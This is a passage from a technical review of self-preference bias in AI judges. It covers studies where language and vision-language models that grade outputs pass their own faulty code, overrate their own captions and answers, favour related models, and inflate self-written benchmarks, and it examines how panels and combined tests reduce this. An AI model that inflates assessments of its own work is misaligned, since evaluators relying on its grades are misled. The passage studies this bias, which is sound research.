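Chen, Wei and colleagues also make the main case that self-preference is often legitimate. Models that solved more problems tended to choose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks. They were also generally better judges. In maths comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right, as were 95.2% of the strongest Llama model's.

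This corrects studies that treated every vote for the judge's own output as bias. But a high share of correct votes doesn't show that the judge checked the answers. Suppose a judge's answer is right and its rival's wrong in 95 of 100 comparisons, and the reverse is true in the other five. The judge could be right 95% of the time by always choosing its own answer. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong, which suggests that it behaved much like this. Its verdicts were mostly correct because its answers were mostly correct, and they would be less reliable against an equally strong rival.

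*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) provides evidence that quality doesn't fully explain the bias. Eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own model's answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge ranked its own model's answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Since they were ranking the same answer, its quality can't explain the difference. Neither the answer's position in the prompt nor explicit knowledge of which model wrote it explained the bias.

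### Captions and answers about images

All of these causes could apply when a VLM judges captions or answers, because VLMs also write those token by token. The perplexity of a caption depends on the image as well as the words, so a caption can be familiar to a model, meaning low in perplexity, because it describes the image as the model would. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* proposes familiarity to explain why all 12 of its VLM judges favoured their own captions, but its main experiments don't test this.

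One example looks more like a repeated mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned a picture of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't there. As a judge, it gave this caption full marks, well above its average of 0.76 for its own captions. Most of the other judges scored the caption below their own averages. Gemini may have misread the picture the same way both times, although familiar wording could also explain the high score.

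A correct description of the image should help a judge notice when an output misreads it. When the researchers supplied captions written by people, GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 1.08 to 0.55 on their standardised scale, but Gemini's rose from 1.84 to 2.64. The scale measures each judge relative to the others, so changes in the other judges may explain part of these shifts. Even so, the mixed result doesn't suggest that misreading the image is the only cause of self-preference.

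The same study offers some evidence for shared training data as a cause. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models. One reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, and the other builds on the first one's data. Models based on Qwen also tended to favour one another. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other too, although they come from different developers. The researchers couldn't determine why, because the developers don't disclose enough about the models' training data and design. The study tested only one-sentence captions, so the size of the effect may differ for longer answers about images.

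### Generated images

When a separate model generates the image, the judge has no token probabilities for it, so the perplexity explanation doesn't directly apply. The judge might still recognise the generator's visual style, or share training data with the generator and prefer similar pictures. The two models might also share a blind spot, such as associating a prompt with the same wrong object. The text experiments don't establish any of these possibilities.

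If one model both generates and judges images, and it produces each image as a sequence of tokens, it can assign a probability to each token. Familiarity could then lead it to favour its own images, much as it does with text. This would also depend on how the model processes the finished image, since it may not convert the image back into the same tokens.

*VIF-Bench* (2026) allows a limited test of whether judges favour their own developer's image generator. It had OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the same generated images. The two judges ranked the generators in the same order. These are the average scores for two OpenAI generators and two Qwen generators:

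| Generator | GPT-5's score | Gemini's score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.55 | 7.65 | 0.10 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 7.49 | 7.60 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-Image-2511 | 4.84 | 5.04 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-Image-2509 | 3.77 | 4.09 | 0.32 |

GPT-Image-1.5 led Qwen-Image-2509 by 3.78 points when GPT-5 was the judge and by 3.56 when Gemini was. Gemini gave all four generators higher scores than GPT-5 did, especially Qwen's, so its slightly higher score for OpenAI's images is weak evidence against favouritism by GPT-5. *MDMR-Bench* also found a larger lead for OpenAI's generator under an OpenAI judge.

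Favouritism could explain the larger lead in VIF-Bench, but so could a difference in how the judges use the scale. Gemini scores images higher than the other judge does, and the gap grows steadily as the scores fall, which would also happen if Gemini graded any poor image more leniently. A test to separate the two explanations would need generators of similar quality from both judges' developers, along with human ratings of the same images.

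## Measuring self-preference apart from quality

A judge that ranks its own outputs first may be biased, or it may be the best model in the test. In *Beyond the Surface*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B and chose its own 93.0% of the time. Three outside models, voting together, chose QwQ-32B's answers 92.4% of the time, so only the difference of 0.6 percentage points suggests self-preference.

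Measuring self-preference requires an estimate of how good the judge's outputs really are. Human ratings are the natural standard, but most of the studies below use other models or programs that check the answers. The choice affects how much bias a study finds and sometimes which judges look biased.

### Subtracting an outside verdict

Chen, Wang and colleagues call their measure the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

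DBG = w − w*

Here w is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer, and w* is the share in which the gold judgment prefers the judge's answer. The gold judgment is a vote among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. A positive score suggests self-preference.

Subtracting the gold judgment can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with Llama-3.1-70B's. It chose its own 52.3% of the time, but the gold judgment was 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Without the gold judgment, the figures would suggest that Qwen favours itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

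The gold judgment is only an estimate. When people compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, close to the gold judgment's 66%. But their choices matched the gold judgment on only 74% of individual pairs. Most of the errors cancelled out in the average, but they wouldn't if the three gold judges shared a preference for one model's style.

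A poor judge can also get a high DBG score without favouring itself. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 5% of the time but the model judges by tossing a coin, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and get a DBG score of 45 points. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, and the larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but they may just be better judges.

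The score also shrinks when the two models are far apart in quality. The underlying theory gives the probability that the judge chooses its own answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b))

where δ is the difference in quality and b is the judge's bias. With b = 0.5, the probability rises from 50% to 62% if the answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% if δ is 3. QwQ-32B's 0.6 points would correspond to about 2 points in an even contest, which is still small.

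### Counting undeserved passes

Some criteria don't need a gold judge, because a program can check them. Pombal and colleagues relied mainly on such criteria in their April 2026 study of text judges. For a judge J and a model G, the overestimation rate is

O(J, G) = G's failures that J wrongly passes / all of G's failures

and the harmful self-preference propensity ratio, or HSPP ratio, is

HSPP ratio = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over unrelated models

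A ratio of 1 means the judge is as lenient with its own failures as with those of unrelated models. Dividing one rate by the other removes the effect of general leniency. The denominator excludes models related to the judge, since the judge may favour them too.

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models each produce outputs on three benchmarks and judge the outputs of all twelve. IFEval has 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench has 177 programming problems, and the judge must decide whether the code passes each test. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check those criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large judge models as the reference.

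| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 |
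| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

The code results show that objective criteria don't prevent self-preference. Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1 on LiveCodeBench. The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven ratios were above 1, but most were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. For example, GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on only seven wrong passes among 32 failures and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

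Very lenient judges can't get a high ratio. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 98.6% of its own failures and 95.8% of unrelated models' failures. Its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures.

A ratio below 1 means that the judge was stricter with itself. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of those from unrelated models, a ratio of 0.71. The ratio stayed the same when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with models of similar quality. But the same restriction moved Claude Haiku's ratio from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.12 to 0.95, so a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence of the direction of any bias.

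### How a ratio of 20 fits with 97% accuracy

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it wrongly passed 128 of its own code's 337 test failures, or 38%. It wrongly passed an average of only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, which gives it an HSPP ratio of about 20.

The accuracy figure covers nearly 70,000 verdicts on code from all twelve models, including verdicts on all the tests that the code passed. Catching all 128 errors would have raised GPT-5's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. A judge can therefore be very accurate overall and still miss more than a third of its own failures.

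The effect on a ranking is also smaller than a ratio of 20 suggests. GPT-5's code failed only 5.8% of the tests, so wrongly passing 38% of those failures adds 2.2 points to its score. The same kind of error adds an average of 0.4 points to an unrelated model's score. GPT-5 deserved first place anyway, because its real pass rate was 94.2%, against 90.0% for gpt-oss-120B in second place. But an advantage of nearly two points could change the order of models with closer pass rates.

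Part of GPT-5's ratio arises because its errors are harder to spot, as the previous section described. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately the twelve judges assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the hardest of the four groups, 15 in the next and 7 in the third. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio fell from 5.97 overall to 1.13 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain much more of its apparent bias than of GPT-5's.

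### Shifts of up to 11 points

On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also measured self-preference in points on the benchmark's 100-point scale. They subtracted the reference score from the judge's score for each model, then subtracted the judge's average difference to correct for leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, GPT-5 by 4.6, and Claude Sonnet by 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick's figure was close to zero, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1 points.

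Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, but not all of that is favouritism. Six other judges, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, overrated it by 3 to 5 points. The same six underrated GPT-5, the strongest model, by 3 to 8 points. These judges seem to compress the scale, which raises weak models' scores and lowers strong models' scores, and Gemma 3 4B probably does the same. Compression can't explain GPT-5's preference for its own answers, because it would have lowered GPT-5's score. The two Claude judges also overrated GPT-5, but only by 1.0 and 1.9 points.

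The reference may also obscure some bias, because one of its five judges, gpt-oss-120B, is related to GPT-5. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the reference, GPT-5's HSPP ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B, which had looked neutral, rose from 1.00 to 1.26, suggesting that it favours itself.

Each HealthBench criterion has a weight that the judge doesn't see. Self-preference varied with the topic, and was stronger for emergency referrals and communication than for conversations without a topic label. Giving those topics more weight would increase the bias in the overall score. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. For communication, the judge having written the response multiplied the odds of an undeserved pass by an extra factor of 6.5, with an interval from about 1.1 to 38.

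### Twelve VLMs scoring captions

The largest measurement with VLM judges also dates from April 2026. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* introduces a method called Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images. Each VLM then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

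Philautia-Eval averages the scores into a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. If Φ(i, j) is judge j's average score for model i's captions, the calculation has two steps:

1. Standardise each judge's column: z(i, j) = (Φ(i, j) − column mean) / column standard deviation.
2. Standardise each writer's row: φ(i, j) = (z(i, j) − row mean) / row standard deviation.

The columns correct for judges that score generously or use only part of the scale. For example, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.82 out of 1, while Molmo gave 0.49. The rows correct for models that write better captions. The philautia score, φ(i, i), measures how far a judge's assessment of its own captions is from the average judge's. A score of 0 means the two assessments match.

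| Model | With human captions | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

All twelve philautia scores were positive in both settings. Without self-preference, each score would have about an even chance of being positive, so if the scores were independent, all twelve would be positive only about once in 4,000 tries. This is strong evidence that VLMs tend to favour their own captions.

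The size of a philautia score is harder to interpret. With twelve judges, the highest possible value is √11, or about 3.3. If eleven judges gave a model the same standardised score and the model gave itself a higher one, its philautia score would be 3.3 regardless of the size of the gap. InternVL2.5-8B's score of 3.02 therefore shows that it scored itself unusually high compared with the other judges, but not how many points it added to its own captions.

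One unusual judge can also distort another model's score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so harshly that its entry in Qwen's row was −3.25, the lowest in the table. This increased the row's standard deviation and made Qwen's self-preference look small. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen's philautia score rises from 0.49 to 0.93, so Qwen may no longer have the lowest score.

Philautia-Eval compares each judge with other VLMs rather than with people. If a VLM notices a good detail in its own caption that the other eleven overlook, it will look biased. If all twelve overrate the same model, the second step hides that error. Philautia-Eval also covers only one-sentence captions.

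### Judges that overlook the image

A VLM that hardly uses the image can't recognise a good caption or answer. Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested for this in *MM-JudgeBias*, using 26 VLM judges and 1,804 examples. They had each judge score an answer from 1 to 10, then removed or replaced part of the input and asked for a new score. If an answer depends on an image, its score should drop when a black rectangle replaces the image.

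Each drop in rating is given as a share of the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 counts as 0.5. The average drop was only 0.29 when the image was black and 0.52 when it was an unrelated picture, but 0.98 when the question was replaced with an unrelated one. Judges thus detected a mismatch in the text much more reliably than one between the text and the image. With the black image, Gemini 3 Pro's drop was 0.91, but GPT-4.1 mini's was 0.05, which means its ratings hardly changed.

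A judge that relies on the wording can more easily reward wording like its own, though these results don't measure self-preference. Lee and colleagues also ran a small self-preference check with three models and found that the judges tended to give their own answers higher average scores. The check compares averages without an independent estimate of quality, so a model with better answers would look biased even if it scored fairly.

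### The same answers under newer judges

Most of the judges in these studies are older than today's leading models, and no comparable measurement exists for the newest VLMs. The most recent evidence comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (autumn 2026), the text-only medical study described in the previous section. Its eight judges include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in their work, then scored and ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one.

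Rank bias, the main measure, is the average rank that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank its author gave it. The study also compared scores on a five-point scale in the same way and counted how often each judge placed its own answer above a rival's.

| Judge | Own answer placed above a rival's | Score bias | Rank bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
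| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | +0.67 | +1.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 |

Which judge looks most biased depends on the measure. Claude Opus 5 nearly always preferred its own answer, but the other judges usually ranked that answer first as well. Qwen 3.5 122B seldom preferred its own answer to a rival's, yet still ranked it higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but this difference, called score bias, doesn't correct for a judge that scores every model harshly. Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did.

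Rank bias is also limited because a model can't rank itself above first place. The other judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average rank of about 2.0, so its rank bias couldn't exceed about 1.0, and it reached 0.97. The GPT models' higher rank bias therefore doesn't show that they are more biased than Claude Opus 5.

Removing the grading criteria made little difference. On a sample of 100 questions, the average rank bias was 1.26 places when the judges ranked the answers on overall quality alone, compared with 1.22 in the main test. As with the captions, bias was measured against other models' opinions. The researchers had not completed their planned comparison with doctors' ratings, so the study can't show whether the models judging their own answers or the other judges were closer to the truth.

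Self-preference may depend on judging generated text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used a task in which models made selections instead of writing answers. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. After controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the researchers found that judges had a small bias against their own selections.

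### Preference for relatives

Measures of family preference face the same problem, since a judge's relatives may also be better models. *Who Judges Matters* shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Judges from four families of open text models compared answers from all four, though no judge graded its own. If P(j, f) is the average support that judge family j gives answers from family f, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the family lift is

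lift(f) = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judge families

The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620, while the other judges gave them 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497, and the others gave them 0.421. The lift, which is the difference between these two scores, is 0.076 for both families. A simpler measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families, is 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi. It makes Qwen look very biased and Yi neutral because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

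All four families had a positive lift, averaging 0.067. Controlling for human preferences on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the effect. The average may be too low, because the judges reversed their verdict in 55% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and the study counts those cases as ties. Among consistent verdicts, the lift was 0.211, but those verdicts came disproportionately from some judges and questions.

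Some judges favour other models from their own family about as much as themselves. In the newer medical study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes the judge's own answer, and the study doesn't report self-preference and family preference separately. But combining the average with the 1.22-place rank bias implies a preference of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for the related model's. Keeping a model from judging itself would therefore remove little of the bias if a closely related model took its place.

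On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed gpt-oss-120B's faulty code 11.9 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. By the same measure, gpt-oss-120B passed GPT-5's faulty code 9.0 times as often and its own 6.0 times as often, probably partly because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot. On HealthBench, the Llama judges were again less lenient toward models from their own family than toward unrelated models, with ratios of 0.72 and 0.78.

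The evidence for a shared preference among the four Qwen-based VLMs in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* is more mixed. After standardisation, nine of the twelve scores they gave one another's captions were above zero and three were below. Only one of the other possible groups of four models had more scores above zero.

### What a panel can correct

If each judge favours its own output, combining several should dilute the bias. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote among five judges from different model families. On LiveCodeBench, the panel passed GPT-5's faulty code 4.2 times as often as faulty code from unrelated models, down from 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, most ratios fell slightly, but none of the reductions was statistically clear.

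GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its favouritism alone can't explain the remaining ratio of 4.2. At least two other judges had to make the same mistake for it to win a majority. The judges' errors did overlap, since their verdicts agreed more often than chance even on tests that every model's code had failed.

Pombal and colleagues attribute the benefit of panels mainly to including accurate judges. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios instead of the panel's ratio. It also associates higher accuracy with more self-preference.

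*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* tested a panel of caption judges called Pomms. It combines the scores of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2-9B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and DeepSeek-VL2, using human ratings to learn a weight for each judge rather than for each criterion. Without reference captions, Pomms had a philautia score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B.

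The philautia score almost guarantees some improvement from combining judges, because it defines bias as distance from the average judge, and a combination will usually be closer to that average than any one of its members. Pomms also treated its members differently, with a standardised score of 0.67 for DeepSeek-VL2's captions and −0.90 for LLaVA-OneVision's. It therefore underrated LLaVA-OneVision, which had overrated itself.

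Agreement with people is a more independent test. The table uses Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings match, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Philautia score | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| Three-model panel | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| Pomms, five models | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

Pomms agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on Nebula, but less on Flickr8k-Expert. Its weights came from a separate part of Nebula, so the small gain may not carry over to other data. A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B agreed with people more than GPT-4o alone did on both datasets. The researchers chose the five-model version because its philautia score was closest to zero, but it agreed with people somewhat less than the smaller panel did.

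A panel's result also depends on which judges are on it. In *Who Judges Matters*, panels with one judge related to one of the two candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Family preference is one reason, and another is that the order of the answers affects some judges more than others. Gemma judging alone disagreed with the balanced panel 58% of the time, mostly because it tended to choose whichever answer came first.

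Even a balanced panel keeps the biases its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared model judges with human raters on the same text. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Adding more judges with the same bias would make the panel's scores more consistent without bringing them closer to human ratings.

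## When one model sets the weights and grades itself

A model that chooses the weights can favour the criteria on which it does well, and one that scores its own outputs can inflate the results. If one model does both, the biases add up. They can also reinforce each other, because inflated scores count for more on criteria the model has weighted more heavily.

### How the two biases combine

Suppose a neutral party sets reference weights wᵢ, and an unbiased judge finds that B's score on criterion i differs from A's by dᵢ (positive when B is better). Then B takes over both jobs. It changes each weight by Δwᵢ and raises its own score relative to A's by bᵢ. Its lead over A becomes

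Σ (wᵢ + Δwᵢ)(dᵢ + bᵢ) = Σ wᵢdᵢ + Σ Δwᵢdᵢ + Σ wᵢbᵢ + Σ Δwᵢbᵢ

The four sums after the equals sign are, in order, the reference lead, the effect of the changed weights, the effect of the inflated scores, and the interaction between those last two effects. General leniency has no effect because raising both models' scores equally leaves bᵢ at zero.

In the earlier example, A scores 9, 6 and 6 for accuracy, realism and appearance, and B scores 7, 7 and 9. Suppose B can both generate and judge images. Reference weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 put A ahead by 7.8 to 7.4. If B instead sets the weights to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, it wins by 7.8 to 7.2 with the same scores. If B also raises its own accuracy score by 0.2 and its appearance score by 0.8, it wins by 8.2 to 7.2.

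| Weights | Scores | B's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Unbiased | −0.4 |
| Reference | Inflated by B | −0.12 |
| Chosen by B | Unbiased | 0.6 |
| Chosen by B | Inflated by B | 1.0 |

The final lead of 1.0 is the sum of −0.4 from the reference lead, 1.0 from the changed weights, 0.28 from the inflated scores and 0.12 from their interaction. The changed weights alone were enough to move A out of first place, but the inflated scores alone were not.

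The interaction is positive here because B inflated its score most on appearance, the criterion whose weight it raised. Appearance contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and accuracy, whose weight B lowered, contributes −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. If B had inflated all its scores equally, the interaction would be zero, because the weight changes sum to zero. It would be negative if B had inflated its scores mainly on criteria whose weights it lowered.

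Real judges inflate some criteria more than others, at least when grading text. Across the five criteria in *PRIMEAPE*, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for a related model ranged from 2.4 to 15.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.5 to 14.6. Pombal and colleagues found comparatively little self-preference on HealthBench's instruction-following criteria, which are easier to verify than most. These studies measure bᵢ but not Δwᵢ, so they can't show whether models also give more weight to the criteria they inflate. Measuring the interaction requires all four combinations in the table above.

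### Why bias needs no intent

These weights could come from B's training rather than from an attempt to win. Training a model on examples chosen for their beauty may lead it both to make beautiful pictures and to give beauty a high weight. The model would then favor its own strengths even if it had never seen its own outputs or a rival's. This is only a hypothesis, and no known study has tested it directly. A direct test would have many models weight the same criteria, have people score the models' outputs, and check whether each model gives more weight to the criteria on which it does best.

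The indirect evidence is mixed. The judges that Cao and colleagues studied applied clearly different weights to the same attributes, so each could favour its own strengths. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites research on how models choose between web pages, in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of the preference rules. If most of what models value is shared, their weights can't differ enough for each model to favour itself. Shared priorities could still favour AI models as a group over people, or models with a typical style over unusual ones.

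### Weights before or after the outputs

A model that sees the outputs before it sets the weights can more easily favour itself. Suppose model B grades its own images against model A's, and only accuracy and appearance count. On a portrait prompt, B's image is 2 points worse than A's for accuracy and 3 points better for appearance. On a landscape prompt, it is 2 points better for accuracy and 3 points worse for appearance. If the same weights apply to both prompts, B's average lead is zero. But if B sets the weights after seeing the images, it can win both prompts by 1 point by giving accuracy a weight of 0.4 for the portrait and 0.8 for the landscape, either of which would look reasonable by itself.

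If B sees the prompts but not the images when it sets the weights, it can benefit only as far as it can predict how the images will turn out. Yang and colleagues impose this limit in ICW. This isn't a complete safeguard, because a model that is bad at lettering could still give lettering a low weight whenever a prompt asks for a poster.

Some systems deliberately show the model examples before it sets the weights. *RubricRM* shows it the two images it is about to compare. *MatrixReward* (2026), which deals with text, shows it four answers to a question, ranked by their existing scores. The model then writes three to five criteria for grading future answers to the same question and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The instructions require every criterion to be justified by the question, which rules out the most arbitrary choices. But many sets of weights could meet that requirement, and the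 ranking steers the model towards weights that reproduce the same order. If the ranking is biased, the weights may carry that bias into the grading of future answers.

A rubric without weights leaves the judge the most freedom. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that define the criteria but don't explain how to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose a rubric for comparing A and B allows any accuracy weight from 0.4 to 0.7, with realism fixed at 0.2. B's lead then ranges from 0.6 to −0.9, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. A judge that names one anyway has added its own premise. The paper calls this silent value completion, a term that describes the unsupported verdict, not the judge's intent. Better reasoning can't solve the problem, because the rubric lacks the rule needed to decide. A judge may add such premises and still agree with people most of the time.

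### When a model writes the test and grades it

The experiments closest to the full setup use text, and their models write test questions instead of setting weights. Writing questions is similar to setting weights because a test with many questions of one kind gives that kind more influence on the result.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that are relatively rare in training data (Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish). All three translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then compared each model's average rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other two.

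They also tested writing the texts and grading the translations separately. When a model only wrote the texts, an independent automatic metric scored the translations. When a model only graded, the texts came from a collection written by people. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked when it did the job itself than when the other two models did it.

| Job | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
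| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grading the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Each of the three models came first on its own benchmark, and Claude came last on the other two. These are substantial shifts in a ranking of only three models.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models showed more bias when they did both jobs than when they only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed slightly less bias doing both than grading alone. If the biases simply added up, the combined figures would be 0.43, 0.68 and 0.40, and only Claude exceeded its figure. So the experiment shows that adding biased grading to a biased test increases the bias, but it neither establishes nor rules out a positive interaction. Xu and colleagues caution that the grading test isn't directly comparable,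 since it used different texts, and a model that already ranks first can't gain any more places.

The bias seems to depend on how well a model writes the language. In Bemba and Aymara, each model fell back on its own repetitive phrases, and 22.3% of Gemini's texts degenerated into long repetitions. Gemini also translated its own garbled texts better than the other models did. When the models translated from English into Bemba or Aymara instead, none consistently favoured itself.

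In a further test with chatbot prompts, the bias was near zero in English and Korean for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher in both languages, roughly the same as in Bemba. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which doesn't fit the GPT-4.1 result. Most image benchmarks use English prompts, so the large effects in the table may not carry over to them.

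Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias, but less reliably when the model also did the grading. Xu and colleagues compared the 50 most repetitive of each model's texts with the 50 most varied. With the varied texts, GPT-4.1's bias fell from 0.30 to 0.20 when the models only wrote the texts, but only from 0.28 to 0.27 when GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded.

### What a self-written test is biased towards

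*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates the sources of bias in tests that models write. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote questions and an answer key, and all seven took every test. Answers were marked correct if they matched the key, so there was no judge. Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test, then compared this ratio with the same ratio on a benchmark written by people.

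On average, the ratio was 0.103 higher on a model's own maths test and 0.058 higher on its own test of language understanding. For an average model, a rise of 0.10 would mean getting 55% right on a test where the others average 50%. To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time.

| Source of bias | What the model supplied | Maths | Language understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
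| Wrong answer key | Answers to questions written by people | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | Questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | New wording for questions written by people | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answer key was by far the largest source of score inflation. A model that puts a wrong answer in the key is likely to give the same wrong answer when it takes the test, and gets credit for it. The choice of questions is more like the choice of weights, and its effect is the closest available measure of whether models test what they are good at. That effect was positive on both tasks but small.

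The effect might be larger when a model chooses the weights freely, because it can move most of the score from accuracy to appearance. The models in this experiment had to write questions for a set task such as maths. The experiment also used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of people to reword and answer the questions, so any errors o3-mini shared with the tested models would affect the result.

SILENCER, Yuan and colleagues' method, has the models pool their ideas for topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answers. It then combines their tests, giving more influence to those whose results agree with the combined result. Averaged over several tasks and two ways of generating tests, the bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with benchmarks written by people rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method required about 30% more tokens.

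Most of the reduction in bias came from combining the tests. In one maths comparison, pooling, rewording and checking lowered the bias from 0.121 to 0.100, and combining the tests lowered it to 0.022. Unequal influence lowered it further, to 0.014. Like a panel of judges, the combined test keeps any bias that all the models share. *AutoBench-V* (2024), which has VLMs write visual tests, similarly uses a set of examiners so that no model answers only its own questions.

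### Fixing and hiding the weights

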